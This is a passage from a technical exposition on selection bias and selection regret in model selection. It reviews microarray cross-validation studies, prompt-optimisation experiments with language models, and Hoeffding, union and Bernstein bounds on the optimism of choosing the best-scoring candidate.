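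Boulesteix and Strobl wanted to separate the bias caused by tuning a method from the bias caused by choosing one. They conclude that the choice of method causes a large part of the total and that tuning adds only moderately to it. The table supports this if one counts the choice among the ten methods first, since going from 16 variants to 124 lowers the colon score by just 3 points. But if one counts tuning first, the 45 variants of nearest neighbours already reach 33% on their own, and the other nine methods lower the score by only 2 more points. Either choice can produce most of the bias by itself, and whichever comes second seems to matter less because optimism grows slowly with the number of candidates.

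They also repeated the analysis with the true labels on random subsamples. The median lowest error stayed at 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate, whether they kept 60% of the samples (37 for colon) or 95% (59 for colon). Smaller subsamples made each classifier worse but also made the error estimates noisier, which lowered the minimum, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

### Genes chosen before cross-validation

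All of these studies selected genes inside the folds, using only the training samples. Choosing the genes once with all the samples, and cross-validating only the classifier built on them, is a separate and usually worse mistake. It biases the score of even a single candidate fixed in advance, so that $\mathbb{E}[S_j] = \mu_j(n-v)$ no longer holds, because each held-out sample has helped to choose the genes used to classify it. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls a gene search on the complete data the most severe form of bias and the choice of the best gene set by its validation score a milder one, and reports finding both in published work.

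*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) measured this leakage on the same colon data with shuffled labels. An SVM started with all 2,000 genes and repeatedly discarded the least useful ones. When all 62 samples were used to choose which genes to discard, the leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When the gene search was repeated inside every fold of a 10-fold cross-validation, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%. The leak was smaller with the true labels, which the genes do help predict. A linear classifier with three genes appeared to misclassify 6.5% of the colon samples, and the corrected estimate was about 15% for classifiers with more than seven genes.

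*Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu, 2008) showed that leakage and selection among candidates can occur in the same analysis. It used data from 78 breast cancer patients to predict from 5,422 genes whether the cancer would spread within five years. The candidates were 14 SVMs, each using a different number of genes.

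- With eight genes chosen on all 78 patients, the error was 0.15.
- With the gene search repeated in each fold, the error for eight genes was 0.29. This was the lowest of the 14 scores, tied with the one for 256 genes.
- With a second layer of cross-validation, which also repeated the choice among the 14 numbers, the error was 0.37.

Leakage lowered the estimated error by 14 points and selection lowered it by another 8. The corrected error of 0.37 is the same as the SVM's error with all 5,422 genes and no selection. In a larger set of 240 patients, 61 of them from the first study, the second layer raised the lowest of 16 scores only from 0.26 to 0.28. Optimism should shrink with more patients, but the $1/\sqrt n$ rule predicts a fall from 8 points to 4.6 rather than to 2. The difference may well be chance, since each estimate comes from one data set and one division into folds, and 8 points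 among 78 patients are about six people.

### Lower scores and worse models

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied problems where selection can make the chosen model worse, which it can't do on data without signal. They define over-fitting in model selection as lowering the selection score past the point where the true error stops improving. The same thing happens during training when a flexible model fits the noise in its training data.

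Cawley and Talbot's main classifier, kernel ridge regression, predicts from an example's similarity to the training examples. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, while the flexible version has one for each feature. Both also have a setting that controls smoothness. They tuned the flexible version step by step on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each to reduce its 4-fold cross-validation score. The average score fell throughout the 100 steps, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

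They next compared the two versions on 13 benchmark data sets, tuning each by its leave-one-out squared error. Four of the results:

| Data set | Training examples | Features | Score, simple | Score, flexible | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| german | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
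| image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The scores are sums over the training examples, so they are comparable only within a row. On eight of the 13 data sets, the flexible version had the better score but the worse test error. The flexible version includes every setting of the simple one, so the best flexible model can't be worse than the best simple model. But on the heart data, the selected flexible model was 6.1 points worse than the selected simple one, so its average selection regret must have been at least that large. The flexible version was significantly better only on the image data, which had the most training examples.

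The tuning minimised squared error while the test counted mistakes, so part of the disagreement could come from the change of loss, although the artificial data show the same pattern with squared error throughout. On two data sets, the flexible version also had the worse *score*. That can't happen at the true minimum, so the search must have failed to reach it in those cases.

Noise in the score leads to poor choices of model, and more validation data reduce the noise. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot used the same training set of 256 examples throughout and chose the two settings of the simple version separately on each of 100 validation sets. With 64 examples in each validation set, the chosen models ranged from badly under-fitted to badly over-fitted. With 256, the chosen settings were closer to the best ones, and few of the models were poor.

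The second half of the paper covers comparisons between classifiers. Researchers sometimes tune a classifier once on all the data and then cross-validate it with those settings. This shortcut made kernel ridge regression look better on all 13 data sets than retuning in every fold did, by 0.02 to 1.19 points with a median of 0.2. The bias was far smaller than in the microarray simulations. Here the training sets had 140 to 1,300 examples, only two settings needed tuning, and the problems contained real signal. Even so, the bias was often about as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

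A second shortcut was common with these benchmarks, which come with up to 100 ready-made training sets each. Researchers tuned on the first five training sets, took the median of each setting, and used those medians for every training set. Cawley and Talbot found that the three classifiers in their study were practically tied when each was tuned afresh on every training set. But kernel ridge regression came out significantly better than the other two when they used the median settings for it alone. Using the shortcut for every classifier doesn't make the comparison fair either, because on five of the 13 data sets it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped a Gaussian process classifier.

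Part of that advantage came from better models rather than from optimism in the sense used here. The median settings still gave lower errors in a control experiment where no test example was used in tuning, because a median of five noisy choices is less noisy than one. But someone with a single training set can't produce these models, so their error is the wrong one to report for that person's procedure.

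### Prompts and larger test sets

Recent measurements often concern prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the winner's curse doesn't depend on training and affects prompts too. If the model's output is deterministic, a fixed prompt gives the same answer to an item whichever fold the item is in. Then $\bar R_j$, $\mu_j(n-v)$, $\mu_j(n)$ and $R_j$ are all equal, and the only noise comes from the choice of test items. Optimism in prompt selection should therefore follow the simple formulas more closely than optimism in cross-validation does.

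In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a larger selection set greatly reduced the optimism. In the main experiment, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. Each round produced four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. A separate set of 600 items gave the true accuracy. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high on average across the four settings. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high. The $1/\sqrt n$ rule predicts a fourfold reduction, to between 3 and 5 points, which fits reasonably well given that later candidates depended on earlier scores.

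The paper found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages, GEPA's validation score rose by 18.8 points with 16 validation items, while the true accuracy rose by 1.2 points. With 256 items, reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points on all three tasks. More accurate scores didn't always lead to better prompts. In the main experiment, going from 16 to 256 selection items raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task. The increase made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, where no variant of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points.

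The older figures therefore shouldn't be applied to large test sets. If the $1/\sqrt n$ rule holds, the 12.2 points that Varma and Simon found with 40 samples would shrink to 0.8 points with 10,000, and the 35.6 points for the best of a million classifiers would shrink to 3.6. Even these smaller figures overstate the optimism for most uses, because all the candidates had the same true error rate, and that rate was 50%, where the variance is largest.

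An old result seems to contradict this. Rao and colleagues also selected four features for a linear classifier from 128 features of pure noise, adding one at a time by leave-one-out accuracy. The accuracy was 70.6% with 100 examples, 60.3% with 1,000 and 59.3% with 10,000, so the last tenfold increase in examples barely reduced it. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the last figure. Even if they had compared all 10.7 million possible sets of four features, the bound $s\sqrt{2\log M}$ for 10,000 independent losses is 2.8 points. The excess over 50% was 9.3 points, which would require either very strong correlation between the losses or an error in the experiment.

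In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with the prompt the search started from, using 3,584 comments. They resampled the comments to estimate how much the best of the 36 would seem to gain if none were truly better than the starting prompt. For accuracy averaged over the two classes, this chance gain was 0.8 points, slightly more than the best observed gain of 0.7.

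Prompt studies often report accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst. Here, each group was the comments that mention one of eight identities. Each group had only about 400 comments, and taking the lowest of eight noisy accuracies adds more noise. The gain expected from chance rose to 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's actual gain of 1.9 points. On a second benchmark, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points in the worst group. Chance would give 1.4 points, so some of that gain was real.

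Marchenko and Somov also looked for selection regret inside the search programs. For each of 12 runs on a multilingual version of the toxicity task, they picked the best candidate on one half of the test set and compared it on the other half with the prompt that the program had chosen. The candidate they picked was not significantly better in any run, though the comparison could only have detected a regret above about 1.1 points.

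## The Hoeffding and union bound on selection regret

The experiments above measured selection regret on particular data sets, but a guarantee has to hold for every source of data and every list of candidates, however their scores are correlated. The standard guarantee combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound and limits the selection regret to a multiple of $L\sqrt{\log M/v}$. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source, that losses lie between 0 and $L$, and that the analyst fixes the candidates before seeing any held-out data.

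### One hold-out set

Take a single split first. The analyst trains all $M$ candidates on one part of the data and scores the resulting models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ on $v$ other examples. Training is over by then, so each score $S_j$ is an average of $v$ independent losses whose expectation is the risk $R(f_j)$. For one such average, Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability of a large error:

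$$\mathbb{P}\big(|S_j - R(f_j)| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-2vt^2/L^2}.$$

The proof works with the exponential of the error. For any $\theta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(S_j - R(f_j) \ge t\big) \;\le\; e^{-\theta t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta (S_j - R(f_j))}\big] \;\le\; e^{-\theta t + \theta^2 L^2/(8v)}.$$

The first inequality holds because $e^{\theta(x-t)}$ is at least 1 whenever $x \ge t$. The second is Hoeffding's lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves using the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ for a variable $X$ with mean zero. This logarithm and its slope are both zero at $\theta = 0$, and its second derivative is the variance of $X$ under a reweighted distribution. A variable confined to an interval of length $L$ has variance at most $L^2/4$, so the logarithm is at most $\theta^2L^2/8$. Averaging $v$ independent losses divides this bound by $v$. The resulting tail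 bound is smallest at $\theta = 4vt/L^2$, where it equals $e^{-2vt^2/L^2}$. The factor of 2 accounts for errors in the other direction.

With $v = 100$ and zero-one loss, a model's score misses its risk by 15 points or more with probability at most 2.2%. But the winner is not a model that the analyst picked in advance, and its score is probably one of the luckier ones. The union bound deals with this by controlling all $M$ scores at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent, so

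$$\mathbb{P}\big(\max_j |S_j - R(f_j)| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2M e^{-2vt^2/L^2}.$$

For ten candidates, the 2.2% bound becomes 22%. For a hundred, it becomes 222%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so a useful bound requires a larger $t$. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ gives $t = L\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)/(2v)}$.

Now suppose that every score is within $t$ of its risk, and let $o$ be the candidate whose model has the lowest risk. Then

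$$R(f_w) \;\le\; S_w + t \;\le\; S_o + t \;\le\; R(f_o) + 2t .$$

The middle step uses the fact that the winner has the lowest score. The deviation enters twice because two things can go wrong together: the winner's score can be too low by $t$ and the oracle's too high by $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selection regret is therefore at most

$$2t = L\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2M/\delta)}{v}} .$$

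Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, state the comparison separately from the probability argument. The regret is at most twice the largest deviation on any data whatsoever, and only the size of that deviation depends on assumptions. (A later remark in the paper drops the factor 2, which looks like a slip.)

A bound on the expected regret follows from the same lemma. The largest absolute deviation is the maximum of $2M$ variables, namely each candidate's error and its negative. The argument that gave $g(M) \le \sqrt{2\log M}$ for Gaussian luck applies to them with $L/(2\sqrt v)$ in place of the standard deviation. The expected maximum is at most $L\sqrt{\log(2M)/(2v)}$, and doubling it gives

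$$\mathbb{E}[\text{selection regret}] \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2M)}{v}} .$$

For unbounded losses such as squared error, which Hoeffding's lemma doesn't cover, Patil and colleagues compare risks by their ratio. If every score is within 10% of its risk, the winner's risk is at most $1.1/0.9 \approx 1.22$ times the oracle's. For linear predictors, the relative error is again of order $\sqrt{\log M/v}$ if the tails of the data are not too heavy. For heavier tails, Patil and colleagues divide the held-out losses into blocks and use the median of the block averages as the score.

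### From one hold-out set to K folds

In cross-validation, a candidate's $n$ held-out losses are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to all of them together. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (Cornec, 2010) avoids this problem by treating each fold separately and then averaging.

For candidate $j$, let $D_k$ be the average loss on fold $k$ minus the risk of the model trained without that fold. Given the training examples, this model is fixed and the $v$ held-out losses are independent, which is exactly the situation of a single hold-out set. Hence

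$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta D_k} \,\big|\, \text{training part}\big] \;\le\; e^{\theta^2L^2/(8v)} .$$

The right-hand side is the same for every training set, so the inequality also holds without the conditioning. The candidate's total error $S_j - \bar R_j$ is the average of $D_1,\dots,D_K$. Since the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

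$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta(S_j - \bar R_j)}\big] \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta D_k}\big] \;\le\; e^{\theta^2L^2/(8v)} .$$

The bound doesn't depend on how the folds are related. In the worst case all the $D_k$ are equal, so averaging them doesn't help and the score is as noisy as one fold. Cornec mentions earlier finite-sample bounds for K-fold cross-validation that were $K$ times worse than those for one hold-out set, in the special case where some model makes no errors.

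The remaining steps carry over with $\bar R_j$ in place of $R(f_j)$. For the average risk of the fold-trained models,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_w - \min_j \bar R_j\big] \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2M)}{v}} .$$

The doubling is unnecessary if one compares the winner with the candidate that is best on average over training sets. Let $o$ now be the candidate with the smallest $\mu_j(n-v)$. Its identity doesn't depend on the sample, so its score is right on average, and only the winner's error remains:

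$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R_w] - \mu_o(n-v) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j(\bar R_j - S_j)\big] \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{2v}} .$$

This is a little less than half the previous bound, but the benchmark is also easier to meet, because $\min_j \bar R_j$ benefits from luck in the particular training sets.

Both bounds contain $v$, the size of one fold, although each score averages $n$ losses. Whether $n$ can replace $v$ depends on how strongly the folds are correlated. With the three trees and 100 patients in five folds, $v$ is 20 and the bound on expected regret is 42 percentage points.

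### The effect of more candidates and more data

The table gives $\sqrt{2\log(2M)/v}$ as a percentage of $L$.

| Candidates $M$ | $v = 100$ | $v = 400$ | $v = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.9 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 53.9 | 26.9 | 5.4 |

The bound depends on $M$ through a logarithm because large errors are exponentially rare. Ten times as many candidates give ten times as many chances of a large error, but the exponent $2vt^2/L^2$ only has to grow by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to compensate, however large $M$ already is. Because the exponent is proportional to $vt^2$, halving $t$ takes four times as many held-out examples. An analyst who increases $v$ from 100 to 400 could go from three candidates to a thousand and still have nearly the same guarantee.

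The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality treats every loss as if its standard deviation were $L/2$, the largest possible value. *High-Dimensional Statistics* attributes this to the inequality's generality. Under zero-one loss, $L/2$ is 0.5. A model that errs on 20% of examples has a standard deviation of 0.4, so little is lost, but one that errs on 2% has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The union bound is also loose because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two scores ever failed together, although the scores of similar candidates often do. Better constants in Hoeffding's inequality would not change much. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that the original versions were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand supplied some missing factors.

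The $1/\sqrt v$ rate can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose 99 candidates have the same risk, one has a risk 10 points lower, and the errors in their estimated risks are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 points, as for 20% error and 100 test examples. The lowest of the 99 estimates is then about 10 points too low on average. One of the 99 is chosen over the best candidate about half the time, so the expected regret is about 5 points. The bound for this case is 32.6 points, more than six times as high. But with four times the data, the standard deviation halves to 2 points, so the same thing happens at a gap of 5 points and the regret is about 2.5 points. Every sample size has a gap at which this happens, and the regret at that gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt v$. Faster rates need a condition that rules out such cases.

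### Choosing when a language model should answer

*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this type to controllers, which decide whether a language model should answer a question directly, retrieve evidence first, defer to a stronger model or abstain. In most of the paper's experiments, "retrieving" means that the model writes down the relevant context before it answers. The paper compares three classes of controller. The simplest takes the same action every time. A *partition router* sorts the questions into a few clusters and assigns one action to each cluster. An *instance-level controller* predicts the best action for each question separately. More flexible controllers can do better in principle but need more data to learn, so the best class depends on the sample size.

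Their Theorem 4 covers the choice among classes by cross-validation. In the notation used here, with $n$ as the number of examples available for the selection,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_w(n-v)\big] \;\le\; \min_j \mu_j(n-v) + 4L\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M)}{v}} .$$

If refitting on all $n$ examples changes each candidate's expected risk by at most $\varepsilon$, the refitted version of the selected candidate satisfies the same bound with $2\varepsilon$ added.

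Jiang and colleagues have a constant of 4 where the derivation above has $\sqrt2$. They get the expectation by adding up the tail probabilities from the union bound, but they overestimate the tail, which doubles the constant to $2\sqrt2$. They then round this up to 4.

A more serious difference is that the theorem concerns the expected risk $\mu_j(n-v)$. The proof has to hold the training part fixed to apply Hoeffding's inequality, so it controls the distance from $S_j$ to the risk of the trained models. Controlling the distance to $\mu_j(n-v)$ requires a further condition, because a candidate whose risk varies a lot between training sets can be selected because of a favorable training set. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ doesn't provide that condition, since it covers only the change in expected risk between two training sizes.

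FOLIO, the smallest of their benchmarks, shows how far such a bound can be from practice. It has 203 logic problems, each with a few premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, plus 0.5 for its risk, and computation adds a small amount, so the worst possible loss is $L = 1.615$. Abstaining adds 1. The best partition router had an average loss of 0.7195, compared with 0.7520 for always answering directly. The gain of 0.0325 is about 2% of the loss range. Over 203 problems, it is equivalent to abstaining on 12 wrong answers without giving up any right ones.

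Jiang and colleagues used nested cross-validation with five outer folds, which leaves about 162 problems for each selection. They don't give the number of inner folds. With five, $v$ is about 32, and for three classes their bound, which has the constant 4, is 0.95 of the loss range. The version with $\sqrt2$ is 0.33, and the one that compares the winner with a fixed best candidate is 0.13. Two inner folds would lower the first two figures only to 0.59 and 0.21. All of these exceed the 0.02 that the best router gained, so none of them rules out a choice bad enough to cancel the whole gain. Lowering the bound with $\sqrt2$ to 0.02 would take about 9,000 examples in each inner fold, or about 56,000 logic problems in total with five inner folds. The bound with the constant 4 would need eight times as many.

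Even these figures are too favourable, because they assume three candidates and the inner loop chose among nine: two versions of a fixed action, four routers with different numbers of clusters, and three instance-level controllers. With $M = 9$ the two bounds are 1.20 and 0.43 of the loss range. The first holds for any choice, because regret can't exceed the loss range.

The table below gives the results on the four main benchmarks. HallusionBench and A-OKVQA contain questions about images, and SMS-Spam contains text messages to classify as spam or legitimate. The last two columns describe the inner loop's automatic choice. Jiang and colleagues ran this loop on five outer folds for each of five random splits.

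| Benchmark | Examples | Best fixed action | Best router | Best instance-level | Automatic choice | Times chosen (fixed / router / instance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 | not given | not given |
| HallusionBench | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 | 0.902 | 0 / 5 / 20 |
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 | 0.386 | 0 / 10 / 15 |
| FOLIO | 203 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 | 0.749 | 2 / 19 / 4 |

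On spam, the possible gain was almost zero because fewer than 1% of messages had a better action than answering directly. On the two image benchmarks, the automatic choice was about 0.005 worse than the best class. The bound with $\sqrt2$ for nine candidates is 0.42 in units of loss on HallusionBench, if there were again five inner folds. A fourth class of controller, which relies on an outside signal when that signal has high confidence, could run only on TextVQA, a set of questions about images that contain text. It lowered the loss there by 0.023 compared with the best simpler class.

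On FOLIO the automatic choice gained only 0.003 over always answering directly, a tenth of what the best router gained. Instance-level controllers were on average 0.035 worse than the best router, so choosing one in 4 of the 25 selections would lower the average result by less than 0.006. That is too little to explain the 0.030 shortfall, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to those 4 selections. If the fixed and instance-level choices matched their average performance, the 19 routers that the inner loop chose must have had an average loss of about 0.747, well above the 0.7195 in the table.

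The likely explanation is that 0.7195 is itself a lowest score. It belongs to the router with six clusters, which the inner loop chose in only 6 of the 25 selections. HallusionBench shows the same pattern, since the table reports a controller built from trees of depth 3, while the inner loop chose depth 4 more often. The "best per class" figures therefore appear to be the lowest of several losses on the outer folds, which nested cross-validation is supposed to keep out of the selection. These figures are somewhat optimistic, and 0.030 probably overestimates the selection regret. Someone who followed the automatic procedure on FOLIO could have claimed a gain of 0.003.

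Jiang and colleagues propose to help the inner loop by removing instance-level controllers from the pool when the data are too few to judge them. Another of their theorems estimates how many examples it takes to tell whether such a controller is better than answering directly:

$$\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\log(2/\delta)}{q\beta^2} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the controller's score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, $\beta$ is the margin by which $\alpha$ exceeds the break-even value, and $q$ is the share of questions that the controller diverts from direct answering. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $q = 0.3$, the formula gives 23 examples for HallusionBench, 45 for A-OKVQA and 1,898 for FOLIO. These numbers can be far below 9,000 per fold because the formula concerns the sign of a single comparison, which is easy to determine when $\beta$ is large. But Jiang and colleagues computed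 $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the outer test folds, so using these values to shorten the list of candidates would have made the list depend on the test data.

They were stricter in another experiment. After the main comparison, they tried a router based on a small decision tree. Its loss on FOLIO was 0.798, worse than always answering directly. On A-OKVQA its loss was 0.374, lower than that of any controller in the original pool, and including it would have changed the winning class. They kept the original winner because they had fixed the pool in advance.

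### When each score guides the next candidate

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model doesn't depend on the examples used to test it. This assumption fails when someone builds a model after seeing earlier scores on those examples, even if the model is never trained on them.

Suppose an analyst uses a hold-out set of 10,000 examples from two equally common classes to score 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the best of them will score about 51.6%. The analyst then reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The classifiers now score about 50.4% on average, and the vote accumulates these small advantages. It scores about 60%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. If the list also contains a real classifier with an accuracy of 58%, the vote will nearly always score higher and be selected,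 for a selection regret of 8 points. The bound for a fixed list of 1,002 candidates is 3.9 points, but it doesn't apply here because one candidate, the vote, depended on earlier scores.

The union bound can still work if it covers every candidate that the search might have tried. Suppose a program tunes two settings and chooses each new pair based on previous scores. If all pairs come from a grid of a million points fixed in advance, then $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ is a valid count whatever order the program visits them in. With $v = 10{,}000$ and 100 points visited, counting the whole grid instead of only the visited points raises the bound modestly, from 3.3 to 5.4 percentage points.

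When no such grid exists, one can instead count the possible search histories. With zero-one loss and one hold-out set of $v$ examples, each score has $v+1$ possible values. A search that follows a fixed rule therefore has at most $v+1$ different second candidates, $(v+1)^2$ third candidates, and so on. After $T$ rounds the logarithm of the total is about $T\log v$, so the bound grows like $\sqrt{T\log v/v}$ and depends on the number of candidates tried rather than on its logarithm. For 100 rounds and $v = 10{,}000$ the bound is 43 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 100 candidates fixed in advance.

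A search has fewer possible histories when each score reveals less. If each score reveals only whether the candidate beat the best one so far, the bound for 100 rounds falls to 12 points, and if at most ten candidates ever do, it falls to 8. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) credits Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt with using this kind of restriction to explain why repeated testing does less harm than the worst case suggests. Another remedy is to add noise to the reported scores so that the search can't exploit small chance patterns in the hold-out set. According to the same paper, hold-out methods of this type can answer quadratically more queries than the standard method in the worst case.

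Machine-learning competitions are a natural test, because contestants submit many models and see each one's score on the same hidden examples. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses them as its main example of adaptive reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which the organisers based on a separate test set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Contestants want a model that works on the final test, so few have reason to exploit the scores as the voting scheme does. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* adds that submitted models resemble one another, so chance tends to shift their scores in the same direction.

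## When selection regret shrinks faster

The Hoeffding and union bound falls only as $1/\sqrt v$ because it has to hold for the gap between candidates that makes regret largest at each sample size. On a particular problem, the gap may be wider or narrower than this worst case, and regret can fall much faster.

### Two candidates

Let the risks of two trained models differ by $\Delta$, and let the difference between their scores be Gaussian with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s_\Delta$. The worse model wins if the score difference has the wrong sign, which happens with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/s_\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Choosing it costs $\Delta$, so

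$$\mathbb{E}[\text{selection regret}] = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s_\Delta}\right).$$

The expected regret is the gap $\Delta$ between the two models times the probability of choosing the worse one. That probability is almost one half when the gap is tiny and close to zero when it is wide, so the expected regret is small in both cases. It peaks at about $0.17\,s_\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is about $0.75\,s_\Delta$, where the worse model is chosen 23% of the time.

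Under zero-one loss, $s_\Delta$ depends on $d$, the share of examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. With $v$ held-out examples, $s_\Delta = \sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/v}$, or roughly $\sqrt{d/v}$ for small gaps. The table uses $d = 0.16$ and gives all gaps and regrets in percentage points.

| $v$ | $s_\Delta$ | Most damaging gap | Regret at that gap | Chance of a wrong choice, gap of 2 | Regret, gap of 2 |
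|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 6,400 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.003% | 0.00006 |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the worst-case regret. But for a fixed gap of 2 points, the chance of a wrong choice is at most $\tfrac12 e^{-v/800}$, so regret falls exponentially in $v$. If the number of folds stays fixed, $v$ is proportional to $n$, so the same rates hold in $n$.

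The calculation extends to longer lists. A candidate can be selected only if its cross-validation error is no higher than the oracle's, so the expected regret is at most the sum of $\Delta_j\,\Phi(-\Delta_j/s_j)$ over the other candidates. If 99 candidates are each 2 points worse than the best one, the expected regret with 6,400 examples is at most 0.006 points, while the slow bound for 100 candidates is 4.1 points.

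### When the noise shrinks with the gap

Regret at the most damaging gap can also fall faster than $1/\sqrt v$ if models with similar risks have similar losses on individual examples. Suppose the mean squared difference between the two losses is at most $b\Delta$ for some constant $b$. Then $s_\Delta \le \sqrt{b\Delta/v}$, and the largest value of the regret formula is about $0.17\,b/v$. For example, if one classifier never errs, the two losses differ only where the other one errs, so $d = \Delta$ and $b = 1$. With 1,600 examples, the worst-case regret is about 0.01 points instead of 0.17 points.

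Bernstein's inequality makes such arguments work without assuming Gaussian noise. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it uses a variable's typical size as well as its range. Let $X$ be the difference between two losses, so that it lies between $-L$ and $L$, and let $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[X^2]$. With probability at least $1-e^{-y}$, the average of $v$ independent copies falls below its mean by at most

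$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2y}{v}} + \frac{Ly}{3v}.$$

The first term resembles the tail of a normal distribution, and the second allows for rare large values. For two classifiers with $d = 0.02$, a hold-out set of 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in their score difference to 9.6 percentage points, and Bernstein's limits it to 1.5.

A guarantee for a whole list of candidates needs a common reference point. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, which need not be on the list, and call $\mathcal{E}(f) = R(f) - R(f^*)$ the *excess risk* of a model. (Selection regret compares the winner with the best listed candidate instead.) The condition for fast rates is

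$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(f,Z)-\ell(f^*,Z))^2\big] \;\le\; b\,\mathcal{E}(f).$$

Squared loss satisfies this condition under mild assumptions. Let the outcome be $f^*(X)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero for every input $X$, and let $u = f(X)-f^*(X)$ be the difference between the model's prediction and the best prediction. The loss difference is $u^2 - 2\varepsilon u$. Its mean is $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$, which is the excess risk, and its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[u^4] + 4\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2u^2]$. If $|u|$ never exceeds $A$ and the noise variance never exceeds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the condition holds with $b = A^2 + 4\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Mitchell and van de Geer (2008) obtain the same constant in *Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection*. If a model moves halfway towards $f^*$, its excess risk falls to a quarter, and the mean square of the loss difference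 falls by at least the same factor.

Classification is harder because a model can disagree with $f^*$ on many examples and still have almost the same error rate. Suppose the probability of readmission is 50.1% for every patient. A classifier that always predicts "yes" is wrong 49.9% of the time and one that always predicts "no" is wrong 50.1%, although they disagree about every patient. Such nearly even cases produce the slow rate. With 100 held-out patients, $s_\Delta$ for these two classifiers is 10 points, so if the probability were about 54% instead, the expected regret would be 1.7 points.

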